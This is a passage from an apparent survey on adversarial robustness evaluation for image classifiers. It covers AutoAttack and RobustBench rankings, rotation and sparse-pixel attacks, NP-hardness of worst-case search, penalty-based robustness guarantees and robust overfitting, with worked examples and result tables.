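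In April 2026, the top network on that list, trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, had 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack. At least 26.29% of the test images therefore have an adversarial example within the budget, even for this network.

The second entry shows how AutoAttack can mislead. MeanSparse adds an operation to the top network that removes small variations in its internal features. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.57 percentage points to 75.28%, an apparent record. But RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy that any known test has produced, and Auto-PGD with BPDA reduced the figure to 73.10%, which is 0.61 points below the network without MeanSparse. The same happened on CIFAR-100, where RobustBench gives MeanSparse 44.78% under AutoAttack but 42.25% with BPDA, compared with 42.66% for the network without it.

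These errors are small, but they can change the order of the top-ranked models, and so can differences in how researchers run the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and used a quarter of the test images, and its accuracies were about 0.5% higher than the official ones. *Auto-ART* (2026) argues more broadly that any ranking based on a fixed set of attacks may stop being valid when new attacks appear.

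AutoAttack can succeed even when a system behaves randomly. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* found the attack very effective against some systems that choose among several networks at random, including a mixture that had appeared robust to ordinary PGD.

Defences can still look far stronger than they are. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested a network that combines predictions from several noisy, rescaled copies of an image. Its randomness and its way of combining predictions masked the gradients. Adaptive searches reduced accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100.

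An earlier version of that evaluation had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the budget, so its attack results were wrong. The loss that a search finds is a lower bound on the worst-case loss only if every change stays within the perturbation set. Testers can guard against this mistake by measuring the size of each final change with code separate from the attack.

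## Does the search still work for rotations, shifts and sparse changes?

Most of the searches described so far let every pixel change by a small amount. But people also recognise an object after it tilts or shifts a little, which can change individual pixels a lot. If a white digit on a black background shifts by one pixel, some pixels along its edge go from black to white, a change of 1 in ℓ∞ distance, so PGD with a budget of 0.3 never tests that image. The perturbation set therefore determines which worst case a search estimates, and it also affects how well gradient ascent works.

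### The slope of the loss with respect to an angle

A rotation by an angle θ followed by a shift (a, b) moves the pixel at position (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + a,  v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + b

The new positions usually fall between pixels, so the program blends the brightnesses of neighbouring pixels. The image therefore changes continuously with θ, a and b, and the loss has a slope with respect to each.

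If a single row of pixels shifts right by a fraction t of a pixel, pixel i takes the brightness (1 − t)xᵢ + t·xᵢ₋₁, which changes at the rate xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to t is the sum over all pixels of gᵢ(xᵢ₋₁ − xᵢ), where gᵢ is the input gradient at pixel i. For a row with brightnesses 0, 1, 0 and gradients 0.2, −0.5, 0.4, and black to its left, the slope is 0 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. PGD can then increase the loss as before, but it adjusts three numbers instead of hundreds or thousands.

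### Gradient steps against a grid

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, compared this search with simpler ones. They allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of roughly 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. The gradient search took 200 steps from a random start. The grid search tried 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles in every combination, or 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 transformations per image. These are the accuracies of networks with standard training:

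| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random transformation | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

The gradient search raised the error by only 27% to 33% as much as the grid search did. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet it did about as well as a single random transformation, so its 200 steps barely improved on the random starting point. The steps were long enough, since each covered 1% of a parameter's range and 200 of them could cross the range twice.

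The implementation may explain part of the failure. An ImageNet network trained with random rotations and shifts had 66.05% accuracy under the gradient search and 65.96% on unmodified images. Accuracy could not have been higher under the search if it had also tried the original image and kept the worse result. But this fix would not have closed a gap of 60 percentage points on CIFAR-10.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift for a few images and found many local maxima with low values. For pixel changes, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues found that separate maxima had similar losses. The MNIST plots of angle and shift had fewer low maxima but had large flat regions, where the slope gives the search no direction. Engstrom and colleagues also found that a network often fails on an image at one angle, classifies it correctly at a larger one and then fails again as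 the angle increases further. Rotations and shifts have only three parameters, which may make poor maxima harder to escape because the search has few directions to try.

Random search works better when harmful transformations are common. If 20% of the allowed transformations cause an error, ten random tries find one 89% of the time, but if only 1% do, ten tries find one about 10% of the time. Engstrom and colleagues found that at least 20% of the grid caused errors for a significant fraction of images, though most images had only a few harmful transformations.

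Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, found the same weakness in gradient search. One of their CIFAR-10 networks had 91.83% accuracy on unmodified images, 89.87% under gradient search and 69.74% under the 775-point grid. This network had been trained against gradient search, which may have widened the gap between the two searches. Gradient search was still useful in training when they added a penalty for changing the output as the image was rotated or shifted. It then gave slightly better accuracy under the grid than training on the worst of ten random transformations.

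A grid can miss errors too, because it tests nothing between its points. Yang and colleagues also tested several networks on a grid of 7,500 transformations, and accuracy was 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points lower than on the 775-point grid. The 775-point results are therefore lower bounds on the worst-case error, though probably fairly close ones.

### Global search in a few dimensions

Grids are only practical for a handful of parameters. A grid over three parameters took only 775 runs of the network per image, but one over six parameters with 31 values each would take almost 890 million, and a grid over hundreds of pixels is infeasible.

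A global optimiser is more selective about which parameter values it tests. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes one called GeoRobust, which builds on an older algorithm called DIRECT. GeoRobust divides the parameter range into boxes, measures the loss at each box's centre, and splits the most promising boxes into thirds. A box is promising if, under some assumed limit on how steeply the loss can change, it could contain the highest loss.

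Suppose one box extends 10° either side of its centre, where the loss is 1.0, and another extends 3° either side of its centre, where the loss is 1.5. If the loss can rise by up to 0.1 per degree, the first box could reach 2.0 and the second 1.8. If it can rise by only 0.02 per degree, they could reach 1.2 and 1.56. The true maximum rate is unknown, so the algorithm splits both boxes. It therefore keeps exploring large untested regions instead of only climbing from the best point so far.

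If the slope is limited, GeoRobust eventually gets as close to the worst case as the tester wants. But with n parameters, halving the guaranteed error multiplies the number of iterations by about 2ⁿ. This factor is about 8 for three parameters, but for 784 it is so large that the search is infeasible.

Wang and colleagues tested a ResNet50 on ImageNet with rotation, scaling and shifts in both directions. Accuracy was 74% on the unmodified images. GeoRobust and a large grid search both lowered it to 46%, and random search lowered it to 49%. GeoRobust took about 4.5 seconds per image. It also gives a "verified" bound, calculated from the steepest slope between the points it has tested. This bound is only an estimate, because the loss could be steeper elsewhere.

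In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) applied the same optimiser to an aircraft landing system. A neural network finds the four corners of the runway in a camera image, and a geometric solver uses them to calculate the aircraft's position. Theau and Ducoffe used 100 test images and counted a position error above 1,000 metres as a failure.

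When only the camera's roll angle could change, Auto-PGD did no better than random search, and when contrast could change too, it did worse. GeoRobust found the most failures at every roll limit from 2° to 30°. With roll of up to 10° and moderate contrast changes, the median error Auto-PGD found levelled off at around 500 metres, while GeoRobust passed 1,000 metres within two seconds per image. In a separate test of how much roll would make 90% of images fail, GeoRobust needed about 15° near the runway and 30° further away. At most distances, Auto-PGD reached the test's limit of 45° without making 90% of images fail, so a developer who relied on Auto-PGD would have greatly overestimated the safe range.

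Theau and Ducoffe blame the shape of the loss, but two other features of the set-up may have contributed. To get gradients, they had to replace the usual geometric solver with a differentiable one, which had a similar median error but some very large outliers. They also assigned an error of 5,000 metres whenever the network lost the runway. A gradient search has no slope to follow when the error jumps suddenly to a constant value, while random search and GeoRobust can still sample points beyond the jump. Such jumps also break the conditions for GeoRobust's convergence guarantee, although the failures it found are still real.

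### Changing only a few pixels

A sparse perturbation set allows at most k pixels to change, each to any valid value. There are about 2.4 × 10¹² ways to choose five pixels from an MNIST image (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026, *FocusBranch*). *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes the set as a union of flat pieces, one for each choice of pixels. The midpoint between two allowed changes may alter up to 2k pixels, so it often falls outside the set.

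For a linear model, neither problem matters. Each pixel's largest possible effect is its weight times the distance it can move in the harmful direction, and the worst change uses the k pixels with the largest effects. In a deep network, that calculation relies on a linear approximation over a large step. When one pixel changes, the predicted effect grows in proportion to the change, but the possible error from curvature grows with the square of the change. Going from a change of 8/255 to a full change of 1 multiplies the predicted effect by about 32 and the possible error by about 1,000.

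*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured how badly this affects real networks. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, and −0.21 to 0.04 on ImageNet networks. The gradient's sign was more useful for choosing a new pixel's value. On ImageNet, the gradient was much better at ranking pixels to remove than pixels to add.

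The paper's search, called GRS, uses the gradient only to suggest changes:

1. Start with k random pixels set to random values.
2. Pick some of these pixels to restore, favouring those that the gradient suggests contribute least.
3. Pick the same number of new pixels, favouring those with the largest predicted effects, and set each colour channel to 0 or 1 according to the gradient's sign.
4. Run the network and keep the swap only if the measured loss has got worse for the network.
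5. If the swap fails, avoid those pixels until another swap succeeds.

A misleading gradient then wastes steps but can't drag the search to a worse point. Sparse PGD, an earlier method, accepts every step, while another, Sparse-RS, makes random swaps and keeps the successful ones. The usual test combines two versions of sparse PGD with Sparse-RS. These are some of the accuracies after 10,000 steps:

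| Network and pixel budget | Better sparse PGD | Sparse-RS | Combined test | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-robust (Gowal), 20 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2-robust (Sehwag), 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse PGD, 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S12, 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

Across 18 settings, GRS was significantly stronger than the combined test on eight, about equal on nine and weaker on one. Checking the loss before accepting a swap mattered most, as accuracy on the network trained against sparse PGD rose from 58.0% to 87.2% when GRS accepted every swap. GRS still misses some errors that the combined test finds. Pooling the results of both lowered accuracy on the XCiT network to 23.4%.

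Exact methods can settle some cases on small networks. FocusBranch, the verifier from Deng and colleagues, tries to prove that a whole group of pixel choices is safe, and splits the group if the proof fails. With a limit of five changed pixels, it proved safety for 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the best earlier tool.

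### What robustness to pixel changes implies

Robustness to one set of perturbations guarantees robustness to another only when the first set contains the second. A certificate for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.1 also covers every ℓ2 change of length up to 0.1, because such a change moves no pixel by more than 0.1. It usually doesn't cover rotations, or changes that can set a few pixels to any value. Errors carry over from the smaller set to the larger, which contains the same adversarial examples.

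Adversarial training on pixel changes can make a network more vulnerable to rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues found that grid search cut the accuracy of an MNIST network with ℓ∞ adversarial training to 1.20%, compared with 26.02% for the ordinary network. Under gradient search, the two networks had seemed about equally robust, at 81.23% and 79.84%. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training helped slightly, with 6.02% accuracy under grid search against 2.80% for the ordinary network. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) likewise found that robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to other kinds and sometimes reduces robustness to them.

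Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that such a conflict must arise in a simple two-class problem. One input strongly indicates the label, and many others each indicate it weakly. Small changes to every input can reverse the weak evidence, while a shift can hide the strong input among the others. A classifier that relies on either kind of evidence is therefore vulnerable to one of the attacks. No classifier can do much better than guessing when its error is averaged over both attacks.

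The trade-off between resisting different kinds of change is less severe on real images. A CIFAR-10 network that Tramèr and Boneh trained on ℓ∞ changes kept 71.0% accuracy against them, but only 8.7% when the attacker could choose either an ℓ∞ change or a rotation and shift for each image. Training on both raised that 8.7% to 65.7%. The accuracy of the network trained on both fell to 56.0% when the attacker could combine the two in one image, using a fraction of each one's budget, with the fractions adding up to one.

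The perturbation set can also determine whether gradients are useful on a given network. Tramèr and Boneh found that their ℓ∞-trained MNIST network had learned to ignore pixel values below about 0.3, the ℓ∞ budget used in training. Most MNIST pixels are black, so an ℓ∞ change within that budget can't activate the units that respond to them. An ℓ2 change can push a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient is zero until they cross it. PGD therefore made the network look robust to ℓ2 changes, but searches that didn't use gradients found ℓ2 changes that it misclassified.

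## When can gradient ascent be proved to find the worst case?

For a linear two-class model, a single gradient step finds the worst allowed change. No efficient method is likely to find it for every deep network, because the general problem is NP-hard. But gradient ascent provably finds it when the loss is smooth and the changes are small enough.

### Why no efficient search works on every network

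A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. "Fast" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe NP-hard problems have no fast algorithm, but this assumption, P ≠ NP, remains unproved.

*Reluplex* (2017) proves that it is NP-hard to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies given linear conditions on the input and output. The proof turns the logic puzzle 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle asks whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied, where a typical clause is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true".

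The following version is close to the networks in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) and *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024):

1. Give the network one input x per variable, starting at 0.5 with a budget of 0.5. A value above 0.5 means true and a value below 0.5 means false.
2. For each variable, compute ReLU(2x − 1), which is positive only if the variable is true, and ReLU(1 − 2x), which is positive only if it is false.
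3. For each clause, add the three matching values and cap the sum at 1, using 1 − ReLU(1 − sum).
4. Output the total over all clauses.

Suppose there are m clauses. If some assignment satisfies them all, setting each input to 0 or 1 to match it gives an output of m. If no assignment does, every setting of the inputs leaves at least one clause at zero, so the output is at most m − 1. An algorithm that quickly finds the highest output could therefore quickly solve 3-SAT.

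Gradient ascent does badly on this network. When x is above 0.5, ReLU(1 − 2x) is constant at zero, so the gradient doesn't push x below 0.5. With small steps, each run therefore tests only the assignment given by its random start. If there are 50 variables and one satisfying assignment, a run has about a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of success. The final outputs would still cluster, because a random assignment has a 7/8 chance of satisfying each clause.

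Finding the worst case for a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it for every such network unless P = NP. We can't infer from this how often a search fails on the networks people train. PGD found most of the true rise in error on many of the small networks that exact solvers could handle, which is consistent with NP-hardness.

The problem stays hard under several restrictions. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove that it is NP-hard even if no layer has more than four neurons. For outputs between 0 and 1, estimating the worst output to within an error below 1/4 is also NP-hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always estimate the smallest harmful ℓ1 change (the sum of the absolute pixel changes) to within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number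 of neurons. The nonlinear units make the problem hard. If every unit just passes its input on, *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reduces the problem to an easily solved linear program. Bournez and colleagues note that their worst-case analysis does not by itself explain how solvers behave on trained networks.

An adversarial example is an easily checked proof that a network is unsafe, but a safe network may have no short proof of its safety. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* shows that several versions of the safety question are co-NP-complete. If NP ≠ co-NP, as is widely conjectured, some safe networks therefore have no such proof.

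Some papers also estimated how slow an exact method must be, using a stronger assumption called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, so those estimates are no longer justified by it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many such estimates still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under an older conjecture. The NP-hardness results never relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

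### Replacing the limit with a penalty

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, get a guarantee by changing the problem. Write z₀ for the original input, z for the changed input and ℓ(z) for the loss at z, with the label and the network held fixed. PGD maximises ℓ(z) under a hard limit on the distance from z₀. Sinha and colleagues drop the limit and charge for distance instead:

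maximise ℓ(z) − γ · c(z, z₀)

Here c(z, z₀) is the penalty for moving from z₀ to z, and γ is the weight on that penalty, so a higher γ keeps z closer to z₀. A simple choice of c is ½‖z − z₀‖², half the squared ℓ2 distance.

Suppose that moving the input by a distance r never changes the gradient of the loss by more than L × r. The gradient is then "L-Lipschitz", and the loss can curve upwards by at most L in any direction. The penalty adds a downward curvature of exactly γ. If γ is greater than L, the penalised loss curves downwards by at least γ − L in every direction, which makes it strongly concave. It then has a single maximum and no other point where the gradient is zero, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck anywhere else.

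The search is also fast. The gradient of the penalised loss is ∇ℓ(z) − γ(z − z₀), so a step of size 1/γ replaces z with

z₀ + ∇ℓ(z)/γ

If two searches are a distance r apart, their loss gradients differ by at most L × r, so after one step the searches are at most (L/γ) × r apart. A search that starts at the maximum stays there, so any other search's distance from the maximum shrinks by a factor of at least γ/L at every step. With γ = 2L, ten steps shrink it by a factor of at least 1,000.

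A one-dimensional example is ℓ(z) = 1 + z + z² with z₀ = 0. Its second derivative is 2 everywhere, so L = 2.

| γ | Penalised loss | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 + z − z² | 1.25, at z = 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 + z − 0.5z² | 1.5, at z = 1 |
| 2 | 1 + z | None |
| 1 | 1 + z + 0.5z² | None |

With γ = 4, each step replaces z with (1 + 2z)/4. Starting from 0, z moves to 0.25, 0.375 and then 0.4375, halving its distance from 0.5 each time. With γ at 2 or below, the penalty is too weak to stop z growing without bound.

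Solving the penalised problem also gives the worst case in the original problem for one budget, the distance from z₀ to the penalised maximum. In the example, the loss at z = 0.5 is 1.75, the highest for any change of up to 0.5. The same is true in general because any input no further from z₀ than the maximum has no larger penalty. If its loss were higher, its penalised loss would exceed the maximum, which is impossible. The search shortfall on that image is therefore zero when the budget equals the distance the search moved.

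The tester chooses γ rather than the budget, but can still work out which budgets the guarantee covers. At the maximum, the distance moved is r = ‖∇ℓ(z)‖/γ. If the gradient at the original image has length g, its length at the maximum is at least g − L × r, so r is at least g/(γ + L). As γ falls towards L, this lower bound rises towards g/(2L). By trying different values of γ, a tester can find the exact worst case for any ℓ2 budget below g/(2L), ignoring the limits on pixel brightness. If the network is very confident about an image, g is often close to zero, so the guarantee may cover almost no useful budget.

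### The worst distribution near the data

Sinha and colleagues use the penalty to study a broader worst case, in which the whole data distribution can shift. They measure the shift by Wasserstein distance. If each distribution is a pile of earth, this distance is the least average work per unit of earth needed to reshape one pile into the other, where moving a unit from z₀ to z takes c(z, z₀) work.

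A Wasserstein budget ρ limits the average transport cost, not the cost for each image. Suppose a test set has two images and ρ = 0.5. An adversary could move both images by 1, at a cost of 0.5 each, or move only one by 1.41, at a cost of 1. If each image could move by at most 1, only the first option would be allowed. Under the Wasserstein budget, the adversary can therefore concentrate changes on the most fragile images, and the worst-case loss is at least as high as under the matching limit on each image.

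Searching over all distributions sounds much harder than searching over changes to one image. A duality theorem reduces it to the same penalised problem. Write φ_γ(z₀) for the highest penalised loss that any change to z₀ can reach. For any distribution Q,

highest average loss within distance ρ of Q = minimum over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + average of φ_γ(z₀) over Q }

By the definition of φ_γ, moving a point from z₀ to z gives a loss of at most φ_γ(z₀) + γ · c(z, z₀). Averaged over all points, the second term is at most γρ, so the right-hand side is an upper bound for every γ. The rest of the proof, which is harder, shows that the best γ makes this bound exact. In the one-dimensional example, with a single data point at 0, γ = 4 and ρ = 0.125, the bound is 4 × 0.125 + 1.25 = 1.75. This equals the loss at z = 0.5, where c(z, 0) is exactly 0.125.

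PGD gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, but γρ plus the average of φ_γ gives an upper bound, which can serve as a certificate. The computed bound is valid only if the gradient search finds φ_γ. If γ is too small for the penalised loss to be concave, the search may return a value below φ_γ, and the computed bound may then be lower than the true worst-case loss.

The certificate also extends from training data to new data. Sinha and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the highest average loss on any distribution within ρ of the population is at most

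γρ + average of φ_γ over the training set + an error term

The proof assumes the loss is bounded. For a fixed γ and a fixed type of network, the error term is proportional to 1/√n, where n is now the number of training examples. Subtracting the clean training loss from this bound gives an upper limit on the worst-case generalisation gap for any ℓ2 budget up to √(2ρ), because each change within that budget has a transport cost of at most ρ.

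The error term can be too large to be useful, because it depends on how many different functions the network could represent, and a deep network can represent a huge number. Sinha and colleagues leave the term out when they plot their certificates. A tester can avoid it by applying the duality formula directly to a test set. The result then covers only those test images and distributions close to them, and the sampling error from a finite test set remains.

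### Conditions for the guarantee

The proof needs a smooth loss, but a ReLU network's gradient has jumps, so no finite L exists. Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth alternatives, such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), which replaces the ReLU's sharp corner with a curve.

Smoothness doesn't remove the NP-hardness. Bournez and colleagues prove that a version of the problem that allows some error is NP-hard for tanh, sigmoid, ELU and other common smooth units, even with at most six neurons per layer. This is compatible with the guarantee because a smooth network can still have a very large L, in which case the guarantee holds only for changes much smaller than those in the hardness result.

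A tester must also know L or an upper bound on it. General bounds multiply together the largest amounts by which each layer can stretch its input, and for deep networks the product is often far too high to be useful. Sinha and colleagues suggest measuring the curvature at each training image instead. This is more practical, but it could miss stronger upward curvature elsewhere on the search path.

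In their MNIST experiment, Sinha and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with ELUs, which had at least 99% accuracy on unmodified test images. With γ at about 0.37, the penalised loss was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. Halving γ, which allows larger changes to the images, made concavity, and therefore the guarantee, fail for more than 10% of them. Sinha and colleagues say that without concavity their method becomes a heuristic like any other. Under large-budget attacks, networks trained with it did worse than those given standard adversarial training, especially when the attacks used ℓ∞ budgets.

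The guarantee does not extend to an ℓ∞ penalty. The ℓ∞ distance depends only on the pixel that moves furthest, so once one pixel has moved by 0.1, the others can move by up to 0.1 without increasing the penalty. The penalty therefore adds no downward curvature in those directions. A tester could use an ℓ2 budget large enough to contain the ℓ∞ perturbation set, but on MNIST an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 needs an ℓ2 budget of 2.8, which may be well beyond the range where the proof holds.

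Without concavity, gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find the worst case. *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) describes gradient ascent with infinitely small steps. This version never lowers the loss and always approaches points where the gradient is zero or where the edge of the perturbation set blocks further progress. Such a point could be the worst case, a lower local maximum or a saddle point, from which the loss still rises in some directions.

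### Flipping a label in one step

Other theorems show that one gradient step is enough to change the label that certain networks predict, but they don't show that gradient search finds the worst case.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study networks with random weights and a single output f(x), whose sign gives the label. They scale each input to have length √d, where d is the number of pixels. Three facts then hold with high probability:

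- The output f(x) is of ordinary size, neither growing nor shrinking as d increases.
- The same is true of the length of its gradient.
- The gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √d.

The network is therefore almost linear around x, and a step of roughly constant length changes the sign of the output. For example, suppose d = 784, f(x) = 0.8 and the gradient has length 1. A step of length 1.2 against the gradient changes the output to about −0.4. The input has length √d = 28, so the step is about 4% of the input's length. As d grows, this fraction shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

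*Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2023) removes the limits on the number of neurons that Bubeck and colleagues needed, and also covers networks with more layers. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that one gradient step flips the label with probability at least 95% on random convolutional networks. The proof assumes smooth units, a fixed number of layers and limits on how the layer widths change.

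*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Ullah and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to trained two-layer ReLU networks whose weights stay very close to their random starting values. Earlier theory shows that such networks can have low error on new data, so good ordinary generalisation doesn't protect them from attack. But the weights of many practical networks move much further during training. In the paper's experiments on images of the digits 0 and 1, accuracy under attack rose when the weights could move further.

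If the predicted label changes but the correct label is the same for both inputs, the network must be wrong on one of them, but the search may not have found the highest loss. In the example above, if the correct label is positive, the logistic loss rises from 0.37 to 0.91. Another change of the same size to the image might lower the output to −3, for a loss of 3.05. The search would then have found less than a third of the worst-case loss, although the error rate would be unaffected because the image already counts as an error.

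Some proofs also show that no other change of the same size can raise the loss much more than the gradient step does. Bubeck and colleagues prove this by showing that the gradient is almost constant in every direction around x. Montanari and Wu show only that the network is almost linear along the gradient itself, so a change in another direction might still give a much higher loss.

Wang, Ullah and colleagues say their result also holds for adversarial training if the weights stay just as close to their starting values. Other adversarially trained networks can resist one-step attacks but still fail under PGD, as happens in catastrophic overfitting. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) uses ideas from cryptography to show that a model can have harmful inputs that no efficient search will find.

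## How does worst-case loss on training data compare with worst-case loss on new data?

Adversarial training lowers the loss that a search finds near the training images, but it may not lower the loss found near new images. Schmidt and colleagues trained a large CIFAR-10 network against PGD until it correctly classified almost every training image altered by the attack. Its accuracy on test images was about 87% without an attack and 47% under PGD. On MNIST, accuracy under attack was around 90%, and the gap between training and test data was small.

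An artificial classifier shows how much lower worst-case loss can be on training data than on new data. It stores every training image with its label. If an input is within ε of a stored image, it returns that image's label, and otherwise it uses an ordinary network. As long as images with different labels are more than 2ε apart, no change of up to ε to a training image can cause an error. The classifier is as accurate as the ordinary network on unmodified test images, but most of these are not close to a stored image, so small changes to them cause errors as easily as they do in the ordinary network. The robust generalisation gap is close to 100 percentage points. A real network doesn't store images this way, but one with millions of weights can bend its decision boundary around the perturbation set of each training image.

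### Sample sizes in the Gaussian model

Schmidt and colleagues worked out how much data a learner needs to be robust in a simple two-class problem. Each example consists of d numbers and a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The numbers are yθ plus Gaussian noise, where θ is a vector the learner doesn't know. The Euclidean length of θ is √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The noise has standard deviation σ, which can be as large as a small constant times d^(1/4).

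A simple learner multiplies each training example by its label and averages the results. This gives a noisy copy of θ, which the learner uses as the weights of a linear classifier. The table shows results for d = 10,000, σ = 5, entries of θ equal to ±1, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25. The scores are for new examples with label +1.

| Training examples | Average score | Random variation in score | Drop under the worst change | Clean error | Worst-case error |
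|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 2,550 | 10,200 | Below 0.01% | About 50% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,350 | 5,400 | Almost 0% | 0.03% |

After one training example, each weight is ±1 plus noise of size 5, so the weights are mostly noise. This does little harm on ordinary examples, because the errors in the 10,000 weights are unrelated to the noise in a new example and their effects on the output mostly cancel. The worst-case change moves each input value by 0.25 against the sign of its weight, whether that sign comes from the ±1 term or from the noise, so the effects on the output all add up.

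The same reasoning applies to a learner with n examples. The average score is d, and when noise dominates the learner's weights, the worst change lowers the score by roughly ε × d × σ/√n. With σ proportional to d^(1/4), this drop is smaller than the average score once n exceeds a constant times ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that about this many examples are enough for a worst-case error of at most 1%, for budgets up to 1/4. One example is enough for a clean error of at most 1%, and for robustness to very small budgets, below about d^(−1/4)/4.

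They also prove that no learning algorithm can do much better. Suppose each entry of θ is drawn from a standard Gaussian, and let z be the best estimate of θ after n examples. Given only the training data, new positive examples follow a Gaussian centred on z, and new negative ones follow a Gaussian of the same shape centred on −z. If no entry of z is larger than ε in magnitude, an adversary can subtract z from every positive example and add it to every negative one. The two classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

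The entries of z are typically about √(n/(σ² + n)) in size, and the largest of d such entries is about √(2 ln d) times that size. The largest entry therefore stays below ε until n reaches roughly ε²σ²/(2 ln d), which is proportional to ε²√d/log d. With fewer examples than that, every learning algorithm has an expected worst-case error of nearly 50%, however much computing power it uses.

### Other data, and images

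The result depends on the distribution. In a second model, each input coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches its class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is enough.

MNIST pixels are mostly black or white. When Schmidt and colleagues added a thresholding layer to their MNIST networks, the networks needed significantly fewer examples to become robust. Thresholding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

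"Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" also reports experiments with networks trained on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs with more than 600,000 training images. On all three, reaching a given accuracy under 20-step PGD required far more training images than reaching it without an attack. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off well before accuracy under attack did as the training set grew. These experiments measure the error that PGD found, so they support the paper's theory only to the extent that PGD came close to the worst case.

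Robust classifiers may remain less accurate than standard ones on unmodified data, even with more training data. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* compares the two kinds of classifier on unmodified test data in the same two models. The robust classifier is never more accurate than the standard one. In the Gaussian model, when the robust classifier is trained against a strong adversary, its disadvantage grows towards a fixed limit as the training set gets larger.

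### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, training for longer rarely makes test error worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training behaves differently. In their main experiment, they trained a CIFAR-10 network for 200 epochs against ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, and measured its error under PGD throughout. They cut the learning rate by a factor of ten after epochs 100 and 150.

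Shortly after the first cut, the PGD error on test images dropped to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though the PGD error on training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. These are their test errors for ℓ∞ budgets, with "best" meaning the point in training with the lowest PGD error:

| Dataset and budget | PGD error, best | PGD error, final | Clean error, best | Clean error, final |
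|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 37.0% | 50.5% |

On the first three datasets, clean error fell slightly while PGD error rose by 6.6 to 8.2 points, so a developer who watched only clean error would have missed the increase. The ImageNet result is noisier and comes from further training a network that another group had released.

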